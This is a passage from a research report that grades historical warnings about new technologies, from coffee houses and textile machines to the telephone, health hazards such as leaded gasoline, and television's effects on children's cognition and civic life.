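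It is less clear whether coffee houses disturbed the peace of the realm. Borus (2021), in *Coffeehouses, the Shift in English National Sentiment in 1673*, argues that the revolution of 1688–89, which removed James II, would have been impossible without a change in public opinion in the early 1670s. An official at the time worried that people were spreading pro-Dutch and anti-French propaganda in coffee houses, so the houses may well have contributed to that change. But people also spread opinions through pamphlets, letters and tavern talk.

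Ralph Verney, a contemporary, predicted that if the king banned coffee, Englishmen would keep meeting over sage or rosemary drinks, or just tobacco. The ban never took effect, so his prediction was never tested. It is also unclear whether the American Revolution needed coffee houses. Rotondi, writing for History.com, describes patriots gathering at the Merchant's Coffee House in New York, but the Boston meeting place nicknamed the "Headquarters of the Revolution" was the Green Dragon Tavern. If a tavern worked just as well, coffee houses may have been convenient for revolutionaries but not necessary. The verdict on whether coffee houses disturbed the peace is therefore "unresolved".

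The English evidence poorly supports the stronger claim that coffee houses destroyed the social order. Cowan finds that a London parish held vestry meetings in coffee houses in the 1670s, a city ward held its inquests in one, and local magistrates later used another for court sessions. The crown also earned money from them, with duties on coffee and similar drinks rising from a little under 2 percent of net excise revenue in the mid-1670s to over 4 percent by 1685. Coffee houses survived largely because local officials had licensed them and found them useful.

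Charles's charge that coffee houses wasted tradesmen's time is also unresolved, because nobody recorded how many hours tradesmen spent over coffee or what they would otherwise have done. Withington (2020), in *Where was the coffee in early modern England?*, notes that historians have associated coffee with sobriety and industriousness, the reverse of the charge. But Withington also shows that England imported little coffee at first. In the mid-1680s there was enough for at most about 50,000 people, or 1.5 percent of the population aged 15 or over, to drink half a litre a day. The drink itself can't have changed the nation's working habits much by then, for better or worse, although men could idle in a coffee house over something else. Some regulars were certainly not idling. Gresham College's *Coffee Shop Society in 17th century London* draws on the diary of the scientist Robert Hooke, who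 noted what he learned from coffee-house conversation.

### Textile workers and machines

In 1786, woollen workers around Leeds published a petition against scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning. They counted 170 machines southwest of the town and estimated that each displaced twelve men. Doubling the total to allow for other districts, they concluded that about 4,000 men had lost their work. They asked who would feed their families while they learned a new trade, and pointed out that another machine might then take that trade too.

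The petitioners expected manufacturers to adopt the machines. They warned that workers would lose their living and that retraining might not save them. The figure of 4,000 probably overstates lasting job losses, because it leaves out any work added if cheaper preparation led manufacturers to process more wool. Early textile machines could also create work elsewhere in the trade. Mechanical spinning made cotton yarn plentiful, and for a time handloom weavers did very well.

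Those cotton handloom weavers later became the best-known losers from mechanization. Historians usually cite figures that the statistician George Henry Wood published in 1910. They are rough estimates, but the changes are too large to be counting errors. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s and only about 40,000 by 1850. Their average earnings fell from more than 20 shillings a week in 1805 to about 8 shillings in 1820 and about 6 in the early 1830s. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so weavers' buying power dropped less than their earnings did, but it still dropped a great deal.

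Power looms explain handloom weavers' loss of jobs better than their loss of pay. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, when weavers' earnings had already dropped by more than half. Handloom weaving was easy to learn, and people kept entering the trade while pay was falling, so much of the early drop probably came from too many weavers competing for work. The number of handloom weavers collapsed later, as manufacturers installed more power looms, bringing the total to about 250,000 by 1850.

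The claim that machines would put textile workers out of work is rated "occurred". The claim that they would impoverish the workers who stayed also came true, but probably in a weaker form, because machines caused only part of the fall in pay.

Society gained a great deal from the same machines. Cloth became much cheaper, and by 1850 cotton mills employed more than 300,000 people. But the mills hired large numbers of women and young people, and a fifty-year-old weaver who had spent a lifetime at a handloom would have struggled to get one of the new jobs. The petitioners were still right, because they had warned about what would happen to workers like themselves. A prediction of permanent mass unemployment would have been a separate claim, and a wrong one.

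### Who really dismissed the telephone?

At least two of the most quoted dismissals of the telephone are not authentic. In one, President Rutherford B. Hayes calls it a great invention but asks who would ever want to use one. Jackson found in *Obama’s Fake Hayes Quote*, a FactCheck.org article, that Hayes said nothing of the kind. In June 1877 a newspaper reported that he listened with a growing smile and said, "That is wonderful." Two years later the White House had a telephone. Elon University still includes the false quote in its online history of the telephone.

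The other fake is a Western Union committee report that calls the plan to put telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it". Wondermark found no mention of it in newspapers from 1876 to 1900 and no copy of the text in any document up to 1950. It seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, when Richard Levine assembled it for an engineering journal from two versions engineers had been passing around. In many retellings, the committee writes to Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, but in 1876 he was a railroad lawyer.

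Western Union's real president was William Orton, and the evidence that he called the telephone a toy comes from Depew's 1924 memoir. Depew recalled asking Orton whether to put $10,000 into Alexander Graham Bell's invention. Orton replied that it was worthless except as a toy, and that if it did have any value, Western Union owned an earlier patent by the rival inventor Elisha Gray. In a later interview, Depew added that Orton came to his house that night to talk him out of investing, which suggests Orton took the telephone more seriously than he admitted. Orton hated Bell's backer, Gardiner Hubbard, who had campaigned against Western Union, and the company was soon making its own telephones to Thomas Edison's design. Orton may therefore have been disparaging a competitor. The remark gets no grade because it survives only in a recollection from nearly fifty years later.

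The story that Western Union refused to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 is also less well supported than it seems. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight* presents it as fact and says it earned Orton the title of worst decision maker in American business history. But Wondermark traces the price to a single recollection from 1915 by Thomas Watson, Bell's assistant. A contract from 1879 is better evidence of misjudgment. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2011) says the contract split the industry between Western Union's telegraph and Bell's telephone, and that historians usually date Western Union's decline and Bell's rise from it. But Western Union may have signed as much because of the patent suit Bell had brought in 1878 as because it doubted demand for the telephone.

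In an 1875 letter to his attorney, quoted in American Heritage, Gray wrote that Bell's talking telegraph was scientifically interesting but had "no commercial value at present". The words "at present" limit the claim to 1875, when Bell had yet to transmit speech, and it was correct for that time. In an 1878 letter, a postal official mocked Theodore Vail for leaving the Post Office to manage a telephone company. But the official predicted that telephone companies would soon outnumber sewing machine companies, so he apparently expected excessive competition rather than weak demand.

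William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, said in 1878 that Americans needed telephones more than the British, who had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He was comparing the two countries' needs and did not forecast telephone sales in either.

The clearest dated case of someone doubting that people would keep using telephones is an 1889 editorial, which Wondermark attributes to *Nature*. It said the telephone "was never a necessity" and that many cities were dispensing with the service. According to Elon University, Bell's system had nearly 600,000 telephones by 1900 and 5.8 million by 1910. If the editorial is read as a forecast that the public would give up the telephone, the verdict is "did not occur".

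Enthusiasts also made mistakes about adoption. Many expected people to use the telephone to listen to concerts, plays and news. A telephone newspaper founded in Hungary in 1893 gained more than 6,000 subscribers, but American Heritage calls this use of the telephone a dead end, and radio replaced it.

### Forecasts of what the telephone would do to society

The claims that the telephone would do harm are less famous. Elon University summarizes forecasts that Pool collected for the 1983 study of telephone predictions. Some people expected the telephone to help criminals, take business from the postal service and ruin the art of writing. Others expected it to help the police, relieve loneliness and bring world peace. There were also forecasts that people would move out of the cities, which could count as a benefit or a harm. The summary gives no names or dates for most of these forecasts, so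 any verdict on them is provisional.

Lists like this are hard to grade. Both forecasts about crime were right about how people would use the telephone, since a burglar can call an accomplice and a victim can call the police, but whether crime rose as a result is unresolved. The 1889 editorial's warning that telephone wires were a "perpetual menace to life and property" is also unresolved, because it gave no count of deaths or fires.

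Worries about privacy held up better, because the harm did occur. Early callers often had to use a public telephone where bystanders could hear them. Switchboard operators regularly listened in, as did neighbors on party lines, which several households shared. Elon University adds that the telephone also gave people some privacy, because a call could replace an unexpected visit or a written record.

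Some of the hopeful forecasts failed completely. John Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, wrote that a world telephone system would one day join all the people of the earth "into one brotherhood". The world got the telephone system, but it also fought two world wars and did not become one brotherhood.

### Real effects, and whether they were harms

The original texts support only part of the case in *The Doomers Were Right*. Textile workers lost their jobs to machines, and coffee houses made trouble for the crown, but the effect of writing on memory is unproven. Its claim that critics overstated the ruin fits these cases even less well. Much of the exaggeration is in later retellings, whereas Charles II complained about wasted time and hostile gossip, and the Leeds workers offered a calculation.

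Even where the effect was real, it was not always a harm. Cowan quotes David Hume, who took the rise of the coffee house as a sign of the "liberty of the constitution", and many later historians have celebrated the political talk that Charles wanted to stop. That talk did damage his government, so his claim can be graded as a forecast of harm to an institution, but this doesn't settle whether England was worse off. algon33 accepts much of this and judges that the innovations were worth it on the whole, but allows that the ancients might have disagreed.

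Some of the essay's other examples match warning to outcome very loosely. Some people feared that Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game, would lead players to fraternize with devils. algon33 counts this as partly right because audiences now accept a devil or an orc as a hero. But the people who panicked feared real devil worship, not a change of taste in fiction. By such a loose standard, almost any warning about a popular pastime could count as correct.

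The choice of examples is also a problem. Writing and textile machines changed society enormously, so anyone who warned that they would change something important was likely to look right. The list leaves out warnings about inventions that spread without having much effect. In fairness to algon33, these examples first circulated as proof that the critics were fools, and they were a poor choice for that purpose too. The handloom weavers alone refute the claim that such warnings always prove empty, but these examples can't show how often warnings prove right.

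| Technology | Claim | Kind | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | Its users will become forgetful | Harm | Unresolved |
| Coffee houses | Tradesmen waste working time there | Harm | Unresolved |
| Coffee houses | Customers spread talk that damages the government | Harm | Occurred, but already under way |
| Coffee houses | They disturb the peace of the realm | Harm | Unresolved |
| Textile machines | Workers will lose their jobs | Harm | Occurred |
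| Telephone | It is only a toy (Orton) | Adoption | No grade, late recollection |
| Telephone | It has no commercial value "at present" (Gray) | Not a forecast | No grade |
| Telephone | Cities are giving it up (1889 editorial) | Adoption | Did not occur |
| Telephone | It will increase crime | Harm | Unresolved |
| Telephone | It will expose private conversations | Harm | Occurred (provisional) |

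## How often were warnings about health hazards correct?

Warnings about health hazards are the easiest harm claims to grade, because people count deaths and tumors, and toxicologists and epidemiologists can often work out what caused them. Two studies have each graded dozens of these warnings, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. One found that 13 of 31 alarms were false, while the other concluded that only 4 of 88 alleged false alarms were really false.

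Neither study is much use for judging adoption claims, because most health alarms concern things people already use. In *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, Mazur (1996) recalls that American shoe shops in the 1940s X-rayed children's feet to check the fit, and that trucks later sprayed whole neighborhoods with the insecticide DDT. DDT was already in use when Rachel Carson warned about it in *Silent Spring* (1962), so nobody needed to forecast its adoption. Adding fluoride to drinking water is a partial exception, because its opponents were trying to stop it from spreading. They usually won when a town voted on it, so their warning affected adoption but didn't forecast it.

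### Mazur's 31 public alarms

In 1977 Edward Lawless published a collection of case studies of public alarms about technology. His team listed more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news reports had worried part of the public, and chose 45 for detailed study. They wanted a representative set but followed no strict criteria, and they left out routine accidents and workplace dangers such as mine disasters.

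In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur, a sociologist and engineer at Syracuse University, graded 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, on subjects that included DDT, fluoridation, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, he planned to judge each warning in hindsight and then look for early signs that distinguished the true warnings from the false ones.

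Mazur judged each warning by what scientists had learned in the roughly 30 years since. Mazur acknowledges the objection that calling one side right is itself political, because experts can legitimately disagree about a hazard and their politics may affect their estimates. Mazur replies that scientists do agree about many hazards, given enough time. This reply is convincing for the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer, but less so for food additives that people still argue about.

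Eighteen of the 31 warnings were valid and 13 were not, a hit rate of 58 percent. With so few cases, luck could have moved that figure a long way. A standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share (0.581), n is the number of cases (31) and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is 0.572 plus or minus 0.164, or about 41 to 74 percent. So the warnings of that period may have been wrong slightly more often than right, or right nearly three times in four. Even this range is too narrow, because the formula assumes a random sample and Lawless's team picked cases by judgment. Mazur also used only two grades, so a warning that exaggerated a real danger would presumably count as valid.

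The most useful early sign of whether a warning was true was its source. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognized institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, an isolated warning was also more likely to be true than one that appeared when the news was already full of health threats. Warnings that sources or journalists had hyped were true about as often as those that got routine coverage, so hype alone is not a reason to dismiss a warning.

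These signs can be unreliable. Carson's warning about DDT lacked both signs of a true alarm, yet DDT did harm wildlife. She had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and readers still remembered two other alarms, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Mazur also found the signs by searching the same 31 cases, so a proper test would need different cases.

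### Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms

People who think regulators are too easily frightened usually criticize the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious danger before the science is certain. The second study, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), started from their complaints and collected 88 cases that earlier writers had described as false alarms. Many came from the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which criticizes campaigners for assuming that a substance causes cancer in people because huge doses caused it in rodents.

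For each case, Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and then for journal articles. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both criteria.

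| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Those who called it a false alarm looked at only one of its dangers | Nuclear power |
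| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Acting against one danger could create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted, and the risk was very probably not there | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false positives were warnings about a technology. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Most scientists now think it does not cause bladder cancer in people. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, after animal studies raised doubts that later research did not support.

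The other two alarms were about corn blight and swine flu. In 1971 the U.S. Department of Agriculture arranged for extra corn planting to make up for a blight that then did much less damage than expected. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people got the vaccine. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

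Four in 88 is low partly because of how Hansen and Tickner defined a false positive. They counted an alarm only if a regulator had acted on it, which excluded 11 alarms, including the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, so that claim was a false alarm in the ordinary sense. It also did harm without regulatory action, because British parents stopped having their children vaccinated, and more than 1,000 people caught measles in an outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013. But not all 11 alarms were false. One concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections.

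Requiring high confidence excludes many more cases. Safety is hard to prove, and when Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified just one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A false warning about cancer can therefore stay unresolved for decades.

The definition also leaves out the size of the risk. Hansen and Tickner's test detects only nonexistent risks, although they describe the critics as worried about over-regulation of minor risks too. Acid rain counts as a real risk because a 1996 US government assessment found damage to certain highly sensitive forests, especially high-elevation spruce and fir, although most forests were not known to have suffered. Under the four verdicts used here, a forecast that acid rain would destroy forests in general would be rated "occurred in weaker form" at best.

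The share of false alarms therefore depends on which cases are counted. The four false positives are 5 percent of all 88 cases, but 13 percent (4 of 32) if only real risks and false positives count. Adding the unregulated alarms to the false ones gives 35 percent (15 of 43), which is not far from the 42 percent in Mazur's sample. The 35 percent figure is a little too high because of the Dalkon Shield, but much of the apparent contradiction between the studies still comes from definitions.

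In 2007 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied to an earlier version of the study in *Regulatory False Positives: True, False, or Uncertain?* He argued that the study labeled highly uncertain risks as real, sometimes for reasons he considered weak, such as that a company had contaminated its own product or that researchers had reported a statistical association, which might not be causal. Some of the grades do look generous. The list of real risks includes the flavor enhancer MSG, which food regulators generally consider safe. But a case that loses its "real risk" grade for lack of proof becomes unresolved, so Cox's objection does more to reduce the 28 real risks than to increase the four false alarms.

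Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and the cases they share with Mazur's book support this. They took at least seven of their alleged false alarms from the book but accepted none as a false positive. They rated two, MSG and mercury in fish, as real risks. If Mazur had judged both false, as their inclusion among the alleged false alarms suggests, counting them as real would raise Mazur's hit rate from 58 to 65 percent. The review of Mazur's book calls the cranberry alarm false, but Hansen and Tickner left it unresolved.

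Neither side was neutral. The chapter appeared in a report that argues for acting on early warnings, and the people who drew up the original lists wanted to show that regulators overreact. The 28 real risks are the more informative result because sceptics had picked all the cases on the lists as examples of needless alarm. Even with MSG and a few others removed, more than a quarter of the cases turned out to involve real hazards. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries deliberately spread doubt about their products' dangers, which would explain how real hazards got onto lists of false ones.

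### Mobile phones and other cases that later evidence might move

Hansen and Tickner left unresolved whether mobile phones cause cancer. Most of the reviews they consulted found no sign of harm within ten years of use. But few studies covered longer use, no study of children was complete, and some pooled data suggested more gliomas, a type of brain tumor, after at least ten years of use. In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic".

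The human evidence since then is mostly reassuring. In 2024 Karipidis and colleagues reviewed 63 studies for the World Health Organization and found, with moderate certainty, that mobile phones probably do not raise the risk of brain tumors, even after ten or more years of use. The COSMOS study, which followed more than 250,000 phone users in several European countries, also found no increase. Animal experiments are less reassuring. A 2025 review, also for the World Health Organization, concluded that strong radio-wave exposure raised the rates of two kinds of tumor in male rats, though the saccharin case suggests that results in rats may not apply to people.

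The claim that ordinary phone use causes brain cancer should now get the verdict "did not occur", at least for the lengths of use that researchers have studied. Hansen and Tickner would count it as a fifth false positive only if governments had also regulated in response. Most governments just issued advice, which would not count. In 2010, however, France banned phone advertising aimed at children under 14, which probably would.

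Two other grades look wrong, one too cautious and the other too confident. The chapter leaves "BSE and vCJD" unresolved, although scientists accept that people caught vCJD, a fatal brain disease, from beef infected with BSE, and it has killed about 180 people in Britain. The chapter also rates homocysteine, a substance in the blood, as a real cause of clogged arteries. That claim is doubtful at best, because in large trials vitamins lowered homocysteine but did not prevent heart attacks. A handful of such changes would not alter the overall finding that many warnings were right and many others are still open.

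### Leaded gasoline, from the warning to the measured harm

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923. The next year, lead poisoning killed five workers and sickened dozens more at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about the exhaust. In the spring of 1925 he predicted that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in almost universal use before the public and the government recognized the danger. Unusually for a health warning, this predicted adoption as well as harm. He was right about adoption, as most American gasoline contained lead within about fifteen years.

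The harm took much longer to establish. After a conference in May 1925, the U.S. Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had 252 men in Ohio examined, some who worked with leaded gasoline and some who did not. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban. But it had only a few months for its study, and it warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease. It asked for more research, but for decades the lead and car industries paid for most of it.

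The best test of whether leaded gasoline raised lead levels in people's blood came when refiners began removing the lead. Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in American gasoline fell by about half. Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average blood lead level in a national health survey fell by 37 percent over the same years, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per deciliter. The two declines closely matched, and the researchers concluded that the reduction in gasoline lead was the most likely explanation for the drop in blood lead.

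Studies of children established that this exposure was harmful. In 2005 Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy. After allowing for differences such as the mother's IQ, they found that a child with 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood scored about 3.9 IQ points lower than a child with 2.4. Typical American children of the late 1970s had levels above 10. Some of their lead came from paint and food cans, but the drop in the survey suggests that gasoline had supplied a large part.

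Henderson's harm claim gets the verdict "occurred" because he had described a slow poisoning that hardly anyone would notice, and it reached nearly the whole population. Someone could argue for "occurred in weaker form", since few members of the public developed the palsy or colic that doctors in 1925 recognized as lead poisoning. The United States ended sales of leaded gasoline for road cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

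Another warning from 1925 had a much quicker effect. Harrison Martland began publishing studies of women in New Jersey who painted watch dials with radium and shaped their brushes with their tongues. About 800 women had done this work between 1917 and 1924, and Mazur reports that 18 had died by 1931. Employers changed the practice once the danger was known. The victims were few, identifiable and visibly ill, unlike children who had lost four IQ points to leaded gasoline.

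### Hazards without an alarm

Martland also overlooked the danger in other doctors' methods. He gave the strongest warnings about radiation in those years, but he aimed them at quacks who sold radioactive water. Doctors at the time were using X-rays freely, and they went on to treat thousands of children, including Mazur, for infected tonsils with a method that researchers decades later found to cause thyroid cancer.

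Neither study can count missed hazards like this, because both start from public alarms. Mazur's 58 percent is the share of alarms that were right, and the share of hazards that set off an alarm could be much lower.

Nobody knows how many hazards went without an alarm. *Managing Technological Hazards*, a book chapter from the mid-1980s, estimated that there were about two hazardous surprises a year worldwide. At that rate there would have been 48 in the 24 years that Mazur's cases cover, more than the total of 31 alarms. But the chapter's examples include AIDS and poisoned Tylenol as well as industrial disasters such as Bhopal, so the figure is only weak evidence that technological surprises were common.

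Other real hazards did prompt warnings, but people ignored them. The European Environment Agency dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, decades before governments did much about either. Its first *Late lessons* report, from 2001, covers 14 hazards. It can't be used to calculate how often warnings were correct, because all 14 were real hazards whose early warnings had been ignored.

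The biologist Jared Diamond argues, in a book Wiener (2005) reviewed, that a warning system with no false alarms would miss some real dangers. Hansen and Tickner similarly suggest that they found so few false positives because regulators try so hard to avoid needless rules that they act too late on real risks. Testing this would require a sample of little-publicized warnings that people ignored and that later proved true. According to a review of Mazur's book in *Choice*, a magazine for librarians, no comparable study of such warnings existed.

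## What did television's critics get right and wrong?

Critics forecast both television's adoption and its harms, so television allows a more direct comparison of the two kinds of forecast than health hazards do. But different people made them at different times. Most of those who doubted that television would sell were engineers, journalists and film executives writing between the 1920s and the early 1950s. The best-known warnings of harm date from 1977 to 1995, when nearly every American home already had a set.

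### Would people buy sets and keep watching?

Collections of failed predictions often include one by Lee de Forest, the American inventor of an amplifying tube that early radio depended on. American Heritage quotes him as saying in 1926 that television might be technically feasible, but "commercially and financially I consider it an impossibility". Terra Media's *Quotes D* cites *The New York Times* of that year for almost the same sentence, with "possible" in place of "feasible". Both are later collections and neither gives the date of the article, so the remark gets no grade under this report's rules.

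De Forest's statements from 1928 are better documented and more careful. Radio Broadcast (1928), a magazine for radio enthusiasts, printed several experts' opinions of television that July. De Forest predicted that practical, reasonably priced equipment for the home would not reach the market within five years, "and very likely not within twenty-five years". He was right about the first five years, since the first sets went on sale in 1938 (Gentzkow, 2006, *Television and Voter Turnout*). The longer forecast, which ran until July 1953, failed because a fifth of households in the largest American counties owned a set by 1950. It would probably have failed sooner if the Second World War and a freeze on new station licenses had not delayed television.

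Time's *Practical Television*, from about the same year, quotes de Forest as saying that television would "never be practical in the home". In the same sentence, he blamed the large motor-driven parts in the sets of the time. He added that engineers would need a new system, based on a different branch of physics. This was a capability claim about one design, and it was correct. The sets that Americans bought after the war produced the picture electronically, with no rotating parts.

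A few years later de Forest was working on television himself and became too optimistic. In *Seeing IS Television in the Home?*, published between December 1930 and June 1932, he called four years "a moderate guess" for a practical home set. *An American Comment*, a newspaper item from February 1932, reports his forecast that fairly clear and entertaining pictures could soon appear in homes. David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America made a similar mistake. He told *Time* that television would be "an art and an industry" in five years, though he would not promise a date for selling sets. Five years later television was still experimental.

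The other famous dismissal is attributed to Darryl Zanuck, head of the film studio Twentieth Century-Fox. He supposedly said that television would lose any market it captured after six months, because people would tire of staring at a plywood box every night. Terra Media's *Quotes Z* lists the remark as "1946, source unknown", so it gets no grade either.

Other people did publish similar doubts at the time. Fortune's *TV's Time of Trouble* (1951) called it "more a dogma than a probability" that set ownership would grow enough to cure the industry's problems. In a speech reported by the trade paper Film Bulletin (1952), Jack Warner of Warner Bros. said that film's competitors were "interesting briefly, diverting briefly" and made inroads only "for a short spell". He also said that television had begun to level off, although he accepted that it had a place in entertainment.

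Sales soon proved both wrong. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) cites polls in which ownership rose from 8 to 82 percent between 1949 and 1955 among Americans who had finished high school, and from 4 to 66 percent among those who had not. By 1960, 87 percent of all households had a set. People didn't tire of watching, either. In homes with television, daily viewing rose from about four and a half hours in 1950 to just over five in 1960 and more than six by 1975.

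Warner had an obvious reason to belittle a rival, just as Sarnoff had a reason to promote a future product. *Fortune*'s mistake was more excusable because the article appeared during the licensing freeze, when the industry could not add stations, and a journalist could reasonably have mistaken a temporary limit for a lasting one.

### The claims of harm

In *The Plug-In Drug* (1977), the journalist Marie Winn argued that watching television harms children whatever the program, because it takes time from play, reading and family talk. Her argument can be tested as a forecast that children who grow up with television will have weaker verbal and thinking skills than they would have had without it. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a later edition of the book as an example of the related claim that television helps explain why average verbal scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, fell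 in the 1970s. Winn's comparison of television with a drug gets no grade, because researchers have no agreed measure of addiction to television.

Jerry Mander, a former advertising executive, went further in *Four Arguments for the Elimination of Television* (1978). He argued that better programs could not fix television, because the harm came from the technology itself. Much of the book concerns the loss of direct experience, which is hard to measure. Mander also made a harm claim that is difficult to test, warning that television would put images from a few powerful people into millions of minds and so prepare a population for autocratic rule.

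Neil Postman, a media scholar at New York University, argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that television was turning politics, news, religion and education into entertainment. He thought television did the most damage when it tried to be serious, and he was not worried about trashy shows. Two testable claims follow from his argument: people who rely on television instead of print will know less about public affairs, and voters will increasingly favor politicians who entertain them.

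In 1995 the Harvard political scientist Robert Putnam named television as the main suspect in the decline of American civic life. The testable version of his claim is that television makes people join fewer groups and trust one another less, and that this accounts for much of the decline. Five years later, in *Bowling Alone*, he attributed perhaps a quarter of the decline to television and other electronic entertainment.

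These critics were mostly explaining changes they thought had already happened, so they deserve less credit for foresight than de Forest does for his five-year forecast. But they committed to causal explanations before good evidence existed. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, notes that Putnam's book acknowledged how little causal evidence there was and took what it used from a single study of three isolated Canadian communities.

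### How uneven arrival helps to isolate television's effects

Comparing heavy and light television viewers doesn't show how television affects them, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Gentzkow and Shapiro demonstrated this problem with American school data. Depending on which family characteristics they controlled for, television appeared to either raise or lower test scores, and both results were highly statistically significant.

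A better method uses the fact that television reached some places years before others. Suppose, with invented figures, that turnout in a town with a new station fell from 60 to 55 percent between two elections, while turnout in a similar town without one fell from 58 to 56 percent. The first town lost five points and the second lost two. If both would otherwise have changed by the same amount, television cost the first town three points. Economists call this a differences-in-differences design. Gentzkow applied it to about 3,000 American counties with an equation of this form:

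Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δᵣₜ + βTVᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is turnout in county i in year t, α captures lasting differences between counties, and δ captures changes shared across region r in a given year. TV is how long the county has had television, and β is the effect of television. X is other county characteristics, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

The method works only if places with and without television would otherwise have changed alike. Stations first appeared in large, rich cities, which might have been changing in other ways. But the war and the licensing freeze of September 1948 to April 1952 made it partly accidental when each place got television. A big-city station also reached rural counties up to about 100 miles away, so Gentzkow could compare them with similar rural counties out of range.

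Other studies compare places that are equally far from a transmitter but differ in reception because mountains block the signal to some of them. Residents' own choices did not cause that difference. Olken used this method in Indonesia, and *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) used it in Italy.

### Did television damage children's minds?

Gentzkow and Shapiro used a 1965 survey with test scores for more than 300,000 American students in grades 6, 9 and 12. In a city that got television in 1954, the sixth graders had grown up with it, but the twelfth graders had lived without it until about age six. If early viewing did lasting harm, twelfth graders should have done better relative to sixth graders in those cities than in cities that had television from 1948.

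They had no such advantage. Each additional year with television between ages two and six raised average scores by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, equivalent to 0.3 IQ points, but this estimate is too uncertain to show that television helped. The study does rule out a loss greater than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. If the yearly effects add up, the largest possible loss over five years would be 0.15 standard deviations, or a little more than two IQ points.

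This also limits how much of the fall in SAT scores early viewing could explain. The average verbal score fell by roughly half a standard deviation between 1963 and 1980, and a loss of 0.15 standard deviations would account for less than a third of that. However, the study doesn't cover the effects of viewing at school age, and it concerns 1950s television, whereas Winn was writing about television in the 1970s.

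*Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2019) used the uneven spread of cable television across Norwegian municipalities to study the effects of commercial channels. Boys with more exposure to these channels during childhood had lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school. The study found no effect on whether girls finished. It concluded that light entertainment probably took time from activities that demanded more thought.

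Durante and colleagues studied Mediaset, the commercial network that Silvio Berlusconi built in the early 1980s. About half of Italians could get a good signal in 1985. People who had access to Mediaset as children did worse on literacy and numeracy tests as adults. Pulse Uganda's *You Are What You Watch* (2024) puts the loss at 3 to 4 IQ points for a difference of one standard deviation in signal strength. That is larger than the biggest loss consistent with the American data for five preschool years with television, although the two studies measured exposure differently.

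Differences in programming may explain part of the disagreement. Mediaset offered soap operas, action series, cartoons and sport, and had no news programs until 1991. Italy's public broadcaster, RAI, showed far more news and educational material. But the amount of entertainment can't be the whole explanation, because American children of the 1950s also watched plenty of light entertainment. Their favorite program in surveys from 1952 to 1954 was the comedy *I Love Lucy*.

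What television replaced probably matters more. In 1959 researchers compared two similar Canadian towns, only one of which had television. First graders in the town with television watched for an hour and 40 minutes a day. Compared with those in the other town, they spent 35 fewer minutes listening to the radio, 33 fewer playing, 20 fewer on reading and films, and 13 fewer asleep. Much of the time came from other entertainment. In Italy and Norway most families already had public television, so the new channels replaced a different mix of activities, including watching the public broadcasters' more demanding programs.

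Differences between families also suggest that television's effect depended on what it replaced. A child whose parents would otherwise have been reading aloud loses more by watching than a child with little else to do. In the United States, the effects on verbal, reading and general knowledge scores were most favorable for children whose mothers had not finished high school, children who spoke another language at home, and non-white children. For children of highly educated parents, the effects were smaller and may have been negative. Hernæs and colleagues also found signs that boys from more educated families lost the most.

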